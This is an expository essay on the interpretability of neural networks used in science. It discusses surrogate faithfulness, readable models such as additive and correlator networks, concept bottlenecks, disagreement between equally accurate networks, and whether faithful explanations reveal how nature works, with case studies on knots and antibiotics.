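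This is weak evidence of how the network distinguishes photon-jets from single photons. Ai and colleagues drew the energies of all the particles from the same range, 40 to 250 GeV, so energy alone hardly separates the classes. A unit that adds up a quantity over all the cells will also tend to correlate with the total energy, whatever else it measures. In one of the networks, unit 93 was the best match for three quantities: the weighted energy (0.998), the unweighted energy (0.997) and the weighted sum of squared energies (0.996).

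Two invented units show how the network could ignore the energy completely. Let E be the energy in GeV, and let y be +1 for a photon-jet and −1 for a single photon:

u₁ = E + 4y

u₂ = E

If E is spread evenly between 40 and 250, its correlation is 0.998 with u₁ and 1 with u₂. A network that computes u₁ − u₂ = 4y cancels out the energy and classifies every event correctly. Switching off either unit would ruin the classification, so ablation would show that both units matter. Showing that the energy doesn't affect the output would require changing the energy while keeping the type of particle the same.

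Ai and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the units, and those that matched a known quantity tended to have larger ones. This is some evidence that the network uses these units, but not that it uses the quantities they match. Unit 26 had a sizeable Shapley value although its best correlation with a known quantity was only 0.415, so the network may well have found something missing from the physicists' list. Ai and colleagues also suggest that it could recover information lost in the calorimeter, but the network's only input is the calorimeter's readings, so everything it computes has to come from them.

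A network may still use a quantity that matches its internal numbers poorly. Cheng (2019), in *Interpretability Study on Deep Learning for Jet Physics*, used linear probes to read known observables from the internal numbers of a W tagger. The R² was 0.67 for each of τ₁ and τ₂, two measures of a jet's cores, but only 0.39 for their ratio, which physicists often use to recognise W jets. A later layer could still compute the ratio from τ₁ and τ₂.

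### Close to the network, far from the target

The W-jet classifiers matched the CNN's accuracy while making some different decisions. The opposite can happen too. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict a number instead of a class, and measured how closely each surrogate g follows its network f:

λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

A λ of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the network exactly. For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92. The R² values for the actual costs were as follows:

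| Model | R² for actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

A surrogate can match a network closely on average and still miss what the network does better than simpler models. Suppose a network predicts its target perfectly, and a linear model explains 92% of the variation in its output. The best linear surrogate then has a λ of 0.92, but it misses the remaining 8%, which is the network's entire advantage over linear models.

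Eshbaugh's surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model, with an R² of 0.67 rather than 0.78. Some loss is inevitable, because no linear model can fit a set of costs better than the one fitted to them directly, but a loss this large is puzzling. If all the figures came from the same records, a linear correction to the network's predictions could raise its R² by the same 0.11, from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical costs. Differences between the records used for fitting and for testing, or an imperfect fit, may partly explain the surrogate's low R².

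In a second experiment, which does not depend on that number, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict house prices in Californian areas with middle incomes, then tested it and its surrogate on richer and poorer areas. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle range and in the richest areas, with λ about 0.65 in both. Yet its typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller in the richest areas, where the network did badly. In the poorest areas, λ fell to 0.29. How well a surrogate matches a network on some data therefore does not show how well it predicts the target or how well it will match the network on other data.

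### What a faithful translation has to match

A translation must first agree with the network on individual decisions, and decision ordering tests this better than accuracy does. To judge an agreement of 0.971, a physicist could train the same CNN twice from different random starting points and compare how the two copies order pairs. If the copies agreed on only 97% of pairs, the observables would be about as close to the CNN as a second copy of it. If they agreed on 99.5%, the CNN would be doing something consistently that the observables miss.

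A translation that agrees with a network on familiar data may not agree with it on other data. The three DNA networks that checked for site A, for both sites or for either site all classified their sequences perfectly, so they would have an ADO of 1 with one another on those sequences. They differ only on sequences with a single site, which their data did not contain. Testing a jet translation on Herwig partly addresses this problem, but the test should compare the ordering of individual pairs as well as the AUC, because two classifiers can lose the same amount of accuracy on different jets.

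When the input is edited, the translation should change in the same way as the network's score. If a physicist adds a particle with almost no energy to an otherwise empty part of a jet, the number of particles rises by one, but an infrared-safe network's score should barely change. A translation based on the number of particles would fail this test, even if it had ordered every simulated pair correctly. The physicist could also compare jets with the same width but different numbers of particles, or photons of the same type with different energies, and check whether the network's score changes as the translation predicts. The evidence from the W-jet and quark–gluon studies comes from unedited jets, so it is stronger evidence that their observables are good inputs for a classifier than that they describe what the original networks compute.

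## Does a network designed to be readable solve the problem?

Most of the methods so far try to work out what a finished network does. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make decisions with serious consequences should avoid having to do this. She defines an explanation as a second model meant to replicate most of the original model's behaviour. If the second model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users do not know which. She therefore recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, so that the model itself is the explanation.

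Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age, criminal record and other inputs correlated with race. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody should use a black box for such decisions without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy.

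The argument works against surrogates meant to stand in for a whole network, but some explanations cover only part of its behavior. A proof that the network assigns every input in a certain range to class 1 is true, even though it does not reproduce the network's other outputs. An exact description can also be unreadable, since the list of a network's linear regions can have a billion entries. A readable design therefore has to restrict what the network can compute, which may reduce its accuracy.

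### One curve for each input

A neural additive model gives every input its own small network and adds up the results:

logit = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

An additive model computes the logit as a sum of functions, one for each input, so a scientist can draw each function as a curve and read off exactly how much an input adds to the logit. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) points out that such a model cannot represent interactions between inputs, which may make it less accurate. Exclusive-or is the simplest case. In any additive model, the logits for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Exclusive-or needs the first two logits below the threshold and the other two above it, which would make the sums unequal, so an additive model gets at most three of the four inputs right. *Sum-of-Parts*, by You, Qu and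 colleagues, proves a lower bound on the error of networks that credit each input separately, and shows that networks that credit groups of inputs can reach zero error.

The usual remedy is to add a function for every pair of inputs, but the network then quickly becomes unreadable. The artificial climate with 458 grid points would have 104,653 pairs, each with its own surface to inspect.

The loss of accuracy can be small on a scientific task without strong interactions between inputs. The single neuron that sorts quark and gluon jets is an additive model with a straight line for each input, and a deep network did only slightly better on jets from a detailed simulation. An additive network could learn the same straight lines, so it need not be less accurate than the neuron.

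The curves of an additive model can be exact without being unique. If x₂ equals x₁² in every case, the same score can be written as x₂, as x₁², or as 10x₁² − 9x₂. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* shows that such dependencies can severely impair the interpretation of additive models, and proposes penalising correlations between the curves' outputs during training. The penalty discourages the third version but does not favour either of the first two over the other.

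This matters for Rudin's own example. Three additive models trained on COMPAS data have similar accuracy, but one disagrees with the other two about racial bias in the data. One model shows no effect of length of stay on the risk of arrest, while another shows a strong increase. Each model's computation is completely clear, but a reader who saw only one model would misjudge how certain the result is.

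### When the curve belongs to a suppressor

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show that additive models also credit suppressors, which only help to cancel noise. A curved version of the earlier examples makes the problem visible. Let the class y be +1 or −1, let d be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x₁ = y + d²

x₂ = d

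The additive model x₁ − x₂² recovers y exactly. For y = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 5 and 2, which contribute 5 and −4 to the output. The decomposition is exact, but a doctor who sees the steep curve for x₂ may conclude that extreme values of x₂ are evidence against the disease, even though x₂ alone contains no information about it.

Clark and colleagues' remedy, PatternGAM, extends the activation pattern from linear to additive models. It replaces each input with the output of its curve and measures how that output varies with the model's total score z:

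aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), z) / Var(z)

Here z equals y, so a₁ is Cov(y + d², y) / Var(y) = 1 and a₂ is Cov(−d², y) / Var(y) = 0. Since the original curves can have any scale, PatternGAM then fits a logistic regression to each curve separately, which stretches, shrinks or flips it. A suppressor's curve becomes flat.

Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM significantly outperforms popular attribution methods and the usual way of interpreting additive models on *XAI-TRIS*, the benchmark with planted tetrominoes. They scored the maps with a version of the earth mover's distance that does not penalise an explanation for missing part of the pattern. Explanations score well on this benchmark when they highlight features associated with the class, so the result does not show that PatternGAM describes the network better.

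In a talk with the same title, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. Besides suppressors, they find inputs that predict death on their own but that the model does not use in combination with the others. They also find somewhat informative inputs that the model uses in the opposite direction. The original curve would mislead a doctor about either kind of input.

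However, PatternGAM's correction can assign a large effect to an input that the network barely uses, because a logistic regression with one input gives the same fitted curve whether the original curve is steep or almost flat. An engineer still needs the original curve to see what the network adds to its score.

Wilming and colleagues think suppressors disprove the belief, which they attribute to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. But Rudin claims that readable models provide explanations faithful to what they compute, and she distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the world. The formula x₁ − x₂² meets her standard. Haufe and colleagues agree with Rudin that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is misleading, but for a different reason. They argue that even a simple model can't be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how its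 data arose. They add that a model with few nonzero weights may still give one of them to a suppressor.

### Networks built from physical correlations

Physicists can also restrict a network to quantities that they already measure. *Correlator Convolutional Neural Networks* (Miles, Bohrdt and colleagues, 2020) does this for snapshots of atoms on a grid, where each site contains a spin-up atom, a spin-down atom or a hole. Two theories, geometric string theory and π-flux theory, predict slightly different arrangements. The network's task is to classify simulated snapshots by the theory that produced them.

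An ordinary convolutional network multiplies the pixels in a small window by weights, adds them up and applies a function such as ReLU. This mixes the effects of single sites, pairs and larger groups. The correlator network keeps them apart. Let xₐ be the weight of pixel a if it is occupied and zero otherwise:

C₁ = Σ xₐ

C₂ = Σ xₐx_b, over all pairs of different pixels

C₃ and C₄ do the same for groups of three and four. If three occupied pixels have weights 1, 2 and 3, then C₁ is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, C₂ is 1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3 = 11, and C₃ is 1×2×3 = 6. The network averages each quantity over the snapshot and standardises it, and the logit is a weighted sum of the results. Each term in that sum therefore corresponds to a correlation between a known number of sites.

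Accuracy was about 63% with pairs only and exceeded 80% with groups of up to four. Larger groups brought no further improvement. None of the ordinary convolutional networks that Miles and colleagues tested did better on the validation data. Forcing all the weights to be positive, which makes the patterns easier to read, lowered accuracy by about 2%.

To see which quantities mattered, Miles and colleagues retrained the final layer with a strong penalty on its weights and gradually relaxed it. The four-site terms entered first and accounted for almost all the accuracy. Several of the patterns fit string theory, in which a moving hole leaves a trail of parallel spins. Others in the same filters were equally common under both theories. The researchers think the network includes them because they connect informative patterns and do no harm. So even with a network designed to be readable, a physicist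 cannot assume that every visible pattern distinguishes the classes.

The design was useful when a network was trained to distinguish real snapshots from simulated ones. The network's filter appeared to search for a spatial pattern, but the single-site term explained essentially all of its performance. The network was just measuring how many sites appeared empty. An ordinary network's filter would not have shown this, because it does not reveal which order of correlation the network uses.

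*Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data* (Suresh, Schlömer and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to distant sites with a transformer in which each layer adds one site to the correlations. The transformer reached 96.4% to 100% accuracy on five artificial tasks. One task was to distinguish grids where the spins around each square always multiply to 1 from grids where they do so only by chance. The most important correlations involved two, three or four spins, depending on the training settings.

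For that task, Suresh and colleagues had to restore a normalisation step that they usually leave out to keep the network simple. Without it, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. The step divides by a number that depends on the snapshot, so a feature labelled as a two-spin correlation may no longer contain only products of two spins. This could be one reason the network can solve a four-spin problem with supposedly simpler correlations.

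### Sparse weights and traceable concepts

For tasks without a list of known quantities, researchers can try to make the network's parts easier to follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2 in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. One model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two neurons to detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention step then copies the type to the end of the string.

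The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. The second result rules out a separate backup elsewhere in the model, but not other circuits that share some of these connections, like the many that passed in the small exclusive-or network. For more complicated behaviours, OpenAI has only partial explanations.

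Researchers know only roughly how much accuracy is lost by making a network sparse. Among models of the same size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve both simplicity and capability, but OpenAI acknowledges that dense models are fundamentally more efficient to use. These results come from language tasks, so they do not show how much accuracy sparsity would sacrifice in a classifier of jets or scans.

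Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, make a different part of the computation traceable. They insert a sparse autoencoder into an image network, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction. Whatever the autoencoder leaves out cannot affect the result. The other layers use a unit without a constant term, whose output for a weight vector w of length 1 is

(w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

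For a given input, such a layer multiplies it by a set of numbers, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one picture of a school bus, for example, "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the logit. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as competitive with other networks.

Here too, contributions that add up exactly to the output do not predict the effect of removing an input value. For example, a unit with B = 2 and w = (0.6, 0.8) gives an output of 5 for the input x = (3, 4), and the second value contributes 3.2 of that. Removing the second value lowers the output by 3.92, to 1.08, because it also changes the angle between x and w. FaCT's contributions correctly add up to the output for a given input, but they change with the input.

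### A name does not fix what a part responds to

Another common design, the concept bottleneck, first scores concepts with names that people chose and then classifies from those scores alone. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object that the part that computes the scores remains unexplained. An invented fracture network shows how much can hide there. Its only concept is "dark line":

score = 0.8 × (line visible) + 0.1 × (scanner B)

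logit = 20 × score − 17

The name "dark line" seems right because a score above 0.5 identifies dark lines perfectly. But for a film with a line, the logit is 1 if the film came from scanner B and −1 if it came from scanner A. The scanner therefore determines whether the network predicts a fracture for these films, even though the explanation correctly reports that the whole decision went through "dark line". A doctor could discover this by comparing films of the same line from both scanners.

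Names can mislead even when they describe a measurement. In the experimental snapshots of Miles and colleagues, a site also appeared empty if it contained an atom with the other spin or two atoms. The network's "share of empty sites" was therefore the share that appeared empty, including some sites that held atoms. The researchers suspect that their simulation had too few sites with two atoms.

In another task from Suresh and colleagues, the transformer distinguishes images with a connected path across the grid from images without one. They made the images without a path by shuffling those with one. Shuffling also scatters neighbouring pixels, so a network could classify the images by whether occupied pixels tend to touch. The transformer relies on two-site correlations, which is consistent with this simpler rule. An image with a single gap in its path would test whether the transformer detects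 a connection from edge to edge.

FaCT doesn't require concepts to be named in advance, but somebody still has to interpret the ones it learns. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues check whether a concept responds to similar things by using a second network, DINOv2, to compare the highlighted parts of different images. A high score shows that the parts are similar according to DINOv2, which nobody can read directly either.

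### What the restriction costs in scientific tasks

A readable network's structure explains only how that network classifies. The correlator network is as accurate as the ordinary ones, but this does not show that the ordinary ones detect four-site correlations. A hospital could replace its current fracture network with a readable one, but studying the replacement would not tell it with certainty how the current network works.

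Whether switching is worthwhile depends on the accuracy it would lose. The scientific tasks in which researchers compared restricted and less restricted models give very different answers:

| Task | Restricted model | Result | Less restricted model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial climate | Linear regression | R² 0.65 | Deep network | R² over 0.99 |
| Snapshots of atoms | Pairs of sites | 63% correct | Groups of up to four sites | Over 80% correct |
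| Snapshots of atoms | Groups of up to four sites | Over 80% correct | Ordinary convolutional network | No better |
| W jets | Six standard observables | AUC 0.9504 | Convolutional network | AUC 0.9531 |
| Quark and gluon jets, Pythia | Seven observables | AUC 0.884 | ParticleNet-Lite | AUC 0.902 |
| The same classifiers on Herwig jets | Seven observables | AUC 0.796 | ParticleNet-Lite | AUC 0.804 |

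Readable networks lost little accuracy where physicists already knew nearly all the useful quantities, but a lot where the model could not express the relationship that defined the classes. In the artificial climate, for example, straight lines were too restrictive, but an additive network would have the right form because the target is a sum of curves. The loss can also change abruptly. With the snapshots, it disappeared when the model was allowed to use groups of four instead of two.

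Researchers could measure these gaps only because they had also trained a less restricted model. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes to find out what accuracy is possible. However, a gap does not always count against the readable model. In the comparison of quark and gluon jets, more than half of the gap disappeared with a different simulation. The New York fracture network got most of its accuracy from circumstances that a doctor would not want it to use.

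Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the results were readable, the team could correct errors in the data, and the most accurate models in the end were sparse. Wetzel and colleagues write that simpler models can capture only relatively simple relations, while neural networks have solved problems beyond human abilities. But Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of meaningful features, which her team spent much of its effort constructing, and she grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. A physicist with seven good observables is close to her situation, while one with only a raw detector image must first find out which quantities to put in the table.

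## Does a faithful explanation show how nature works?

Oh and Jin argue that perfect accuracy and perfect faithfulness together cannot establish how nature works, because neither score takes the phenomenon's structure as an input. By structure they mean its causes, its mechanisms and how it would respond to changes.

An invented case makes the gap visible. Let a and b be the activity of two genes, A and B, in a cell. Gene A makes the cell resistant to a drug when a exceeds 1. It also switches on gene B, which has no effect on resistance, and in every cell that anyone has collected, b = 2a. Two networks predict resistance:

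network 1: logit = 4a − 4

network 2: logit = 2b − 4

The two networks compute the same logit for every collected cell, so both classify all of these cells correctly and with equal confidence. A faithful attribution gives all the importance to gene A in network 1 and to gene B in network 2. A biologist who trained network 2 would therefore identify the wrong gene, even though the network is perfectly accurate on these cells and the explanation is perfectly faithful.

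Collecting more cells of the same kind doesn't help, because b = 2a in those too. Disabling gene B in a resistant cell does:

| Cell | a | b | Network 1 | Network 2 | What the cell does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.5 | 3 | 2, resistant | 2, resistant | Resists the drug |
| Gene B disabled | 1.5 | 0 | 2, resistant | −4, not resistant | Resists the drug |

The biologist can calculate every column except the last from the networks. Disabling gene A would not have shown her which network is right, because b would also have dropped to zero and both networks would have correctly predicted the loss of resistance. To choose the useful experiment, she needs some idea of which gene might control the other.

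Oh and Jin's real example comes from DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the networks relied on the markers, as the maps indicated. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance.

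The way staff position a patient is a harder problem, because part of it was related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If that relationship holds at every hospital, testing on ordinary X-rays cannot reveal whether a network relies on it. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether it does, but someone has to know enough about the phenomenon to look for such a patient or create the image.

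Even a network that agrees with nature on every possible input may work differently inside. Suppose a cell responds to the stronger of two signals, a and b. Both of these networks compute that response exactly:

a + ReLU(b − a)

b + ReLU(a − b)

A faithful explanation of the first network is that it starts with a and adds any amount by which b exceeds a. The second network does the same with a and b swapped. At most one of these explanations describes the cell. Comparing outputs can't show which one, if either, so a biologist would have to examine the cell's pathways.

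Oh and Jin argue that when scientists build known causes into a network to make it work the way nature does, the structure comes from the scientists, and the network can still carry out each built-in step in its own way. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, studied a network of this kind, P-NET, whose hidden units stand for real biological concepts. They trained it on patients' mutation data and found that its interpretations varied and that biases in the biological knowledge behind the design influenced them.

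### Equally accurate networks, different explanations

Many models can fit the same data about equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in one source of randomness, such as their starting weights or the order of the training data. They then compared attributions between pairs of networks that assigned the same input to the same class. Networks of similar accuracy could still rely on different features. For tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between the top-ranked features, while for images the source of randomness mattered less. The effect appeared on standard benchmarks such as pictures of clothing, so it does not require unusually messy scientific data.

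Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, had earlier found something similar in medicine. They retrained one network design to detect oedema, here fluid in the lungs, using 77,483 chest X-rays. The average accuracy was 75.5% when they varied the random seed and 76.0% when they varied the order of the training images, with standard deviations of about 1 percentage point. To compare the explanations from two networks, they trained a classifier to tell from an attribution which network it belonged to. If that classifier is right with probability M, then

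consistency = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

The consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. Watson and colleagues report an average of about 33%, so the classifier was right about five times in six.

That figure may exaggerate the disagreement. If one network always gave a certain pixel an importance of 0.001 and the other always gave it 0.002, the consistency would be 0 although no doctor would notice the difference. Watson and colleagues wanted a measure sensitive to small changes, and they also scored the classifier on the same attributions it was trained on, which inflates its score. The result shows that the explanations differed systematically, but not that they highlighted different parts of the lungs.

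High consistency would not have shown that the explanations were true of the disease. Watson and colleagues trained support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on handwritten digits and found a consistency of 94%. Training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so each run should produce nearly the same classifier. The support vector machines were also less accurate than the neural networks, at about 94% compared with 98% or more for most networks.

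More recently, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, trained networks to recognise influenza-infected lung cells from the amounts of various molecules, and ranked the molecules with a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT. When they retrained the same network with different starting weights and different random dropout, which switches off some units during training, molecules near the top of the ranking in one run could fall below the median in another.

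This is unsurprising given that the experiments used 2,146 proteins and 120 metabolites but only 60 samples, 45 for training and 15 for testing. With so many molecules and so few samples, many different sets of molecules can separate infected cells from healthy ones, and 15 test samples are too few to show which set is slightly better. Claborne and colleagues suggest that correlated molecules may be essentially interchangeable. A biologist looking for a marker of infection can retrain the network many times and keep the molecules that always rank high. This protects her from accidents of a single run, but a molecule like gene B could still rank high every time.

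### "Could be" and "is"

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about the world from a network without knowing how the network works. She starts with a much simpler model, in which the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a board and moved a coin whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule allowed mixed neighbourhoods. This shows how segregation could arise without institutional racism. Finding out whether real neighbourhoods became segregated that way requires evidence about people. Studies of people's actual preferences provided some limited support, but only years later.

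Philosophers call the two kinds of answer how-possibly and how-actually explanations. Sullivan's term for the lack of evidence connecting a model to its target is link uncertainty, and she thinks that this, rather than the model's opacity, limits what we can understand with it. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that recognises melanoma from photographs of moles has strong support, because doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer.
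- Deep Patient, which predicts future diseases from medical records, has less. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspect that this is because doctors routinely screen for it, so that the frequency of tests reveals little. The network may therefore partly track doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also tracked grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

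The last case is strong evidence for Sullivan's view, since a high score gave no support to the causal theory. The melanoma case is less clear, because evidence that a mole's appearance matters does not show that this network relies on the mole. If doctors tended to photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, the network could be detecting the ruler. A faithful explanation would then help by showing which link needs evidence.

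Sullivan says that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records. This claim is about the records and falls well short of a possible account of how schizophrenia develops. Oh and Jin are stricter about such accounts. In their view, even "this could be how it works" needs support from existing theory, from similar systems with a known structure or from the prospect of an experiment, because researchers cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it reflects a real cause or a coincidence in the data that helps prediction.

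Before his paper with Jin, Oh defended imperfect explanations in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) against Rudin's objection that they misrepresent the network. He points out that science routinely makes progress with simplified models that are partly false. A readable model is itself an approximation of the world, so anyone who accepts such a model has no principled reason to reject an approximate explanation of a network. Scientists can use such an explanation as long as they state where it holds and test what it suggests.

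The comparison leaves out that errors can accumulate. If a network with two classes matches nature in 90% of cases and an explanation matches the network in 90%, the explanation may match nature in only 80%. A readable model that matches nature in 90% of cases avoids the second source of error. But Oh's argument doesn't require the explanation to be accurate enough to replace an experiment, because he expects an experiment or a statistical test to follow.

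His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Biologists usually focus on the beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex and body mass index. The measurements support the association without relying on the heat map, but they don't show that fat cells damage the islets, though that remains possible.

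Juan Durán's computational reliabilism is an account of when we may believe a computer's output. As Oh summarises it, a belief can be justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow the steps. Signs of reliability include sound design and maintenance of the algorithm, agreement with accepted theory and expert judgement, and acceptance by the scientific community. This explains well why a doctor may trust a laboratory test without knowing its chemistry. It would also justify trusting both gene networks' predictions about ordinary cells. Oh and Jin accept this much, and object only to using a record of correct predictions as evidence about mechanism.

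A reliabilist could respond by asking instead how often hypotheses suggested by a certain kind of explanation have survived experiments. A long record of success would give some reason to believe the next hypothesis before anyone tests it. But that record depends on experimental results, so it already contains the outside evidence that Oh and Jin require.

Schuster and Boge propose robustness as a condition for trusting an explanation. Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of a network, and each method should give similar explanations for similar networks or inputs. Agreement supports trust only if the methods also give different explanations for networks or inputs that really differ, since a method that always produced the same explanation would also be consistent. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not ensure correctness and that their study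 is purely conceptual.

The two gene networks show how applying these conditions can go wrong. Schuster and Boge suggest measuring the similarity of two networks mainly by their outputs, although they allow that the internal design may sometimes matter too. The gene networks give identical outputs on the collected cells, so by that measure a robust method should explain them alike. A faithful method would fail this test because it has to credit gene A in one network and gene B in the other. If researchers also compare the weights, the networks count as different and the method passes. Neither version of the test involves the cell itself, so robustness can support a claim about a network but not about drug resistance.

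These positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the claim that gene B could make cells resistant from the claim that it does. The first is a reasonable hypothesis if biologists know of a way it might happen, and a faithful explanation of network 2 is a good reason to test it. The second needs the experiment, which in this case refutes it. Sullivan, Oh, and Oh and Jin all require outside evidence for the second claim, but they disagree about how much a network contributes before that evidence is available.

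### A theorem about knots

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues used an explanation to find a relation between properties of knots. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it with numbers that stay the same when the loop is bent or stretched without being cut. For a large family called hyperbolic knots, some of these numbers describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Another, the signature σ, is a whole number that comes from a different branch of mathematics. The researchers suspected that the signature was connected to the geometric numbers, so they trained a network to predict it from them.

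The network did much better than chance. To see which inputs mattered, the researchers calculated gradients and averaged their size over many knots. Three numbers stood out, all of which describe the shape of a tube-like boundary around the knot. A network trained on these three alone was about as accurate, which shows that they contain most of the useful information, though not that the original network used them in any particular way. The mathematicians then combined the three into a single quantity, the slope, and conjectured that for every hyperbolic knot

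|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where the volume is that of the space around the knot and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

Several large datasets supported this conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed knots that violate it, and then proved a corrected version:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here r is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has narrow places, so the theorem allows a larger difference for such knots. Neither the network's accuracy nor the gradients could show why the conjecture had failed, because the knots that break it were too unusual to appear in the data.

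The explanation reduced a long list of candidates to three, and people who knew the geometry turned those three into a formula. The proof then established the relation for all hyperbolic knots without relying on the network, so the theorem would hold even if the gradients had been misleading. Sullivan leaves open what could connect a model to its target in mathematics, where experiments are not the usual evidence, but in this case a proof connected them.

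### A new class of antibiotics

Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, used explanations to search for drugs. According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they first measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells. Graph neural networks trained on the results then made predictions for 12,076,365 other compounds.

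For compounds with promising predictions, a search algorithm removed parts of the molecule and looked for a small fragment for which the network still predicted high activity. This tests whether the fragment is sufficient for the network to give a high score. Compounds that share such a fragment form a possible class of antibiotics. A class is more useful to a chemist than a list of unrelated molecules because she can design new members and improve them.

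Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* came disproportionately from the classes that the fragments had suggested. This result is a small part of the track record that a reliabilist could ask for. One class worked against two kinds of bacteria that resist common antibiotics, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* reports that it also worked in infected mice.

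The explanation provided a possible way to group the molecules, and experiments showed that some of them kill bacteria or stop their growth. A network's score could not have shown this, even if the fragment faithfully explained the score. A successful drug also doesn't prove that the explanation was faithful, because a compound may be active for reasons other than the fragment. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* therefore goes too far when it treats the results as proof that such networks can be interpreted well.

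The discovery of another antibiotic, halicin, shows that an experiment can confirm a prediction without any explanation. Stokes and colleagues found halicin, which hardly resembles known antibiotics, using a deep network that produced predictions but no explanations. In the later study, the fragments added a hypothesis about a whole class. Testing that hypothesis directly takes a further experiment, in which a chemist alters the fragment, leaves the rest of the molecule unchanged, and measures whether the new compound still stops the bacteria.
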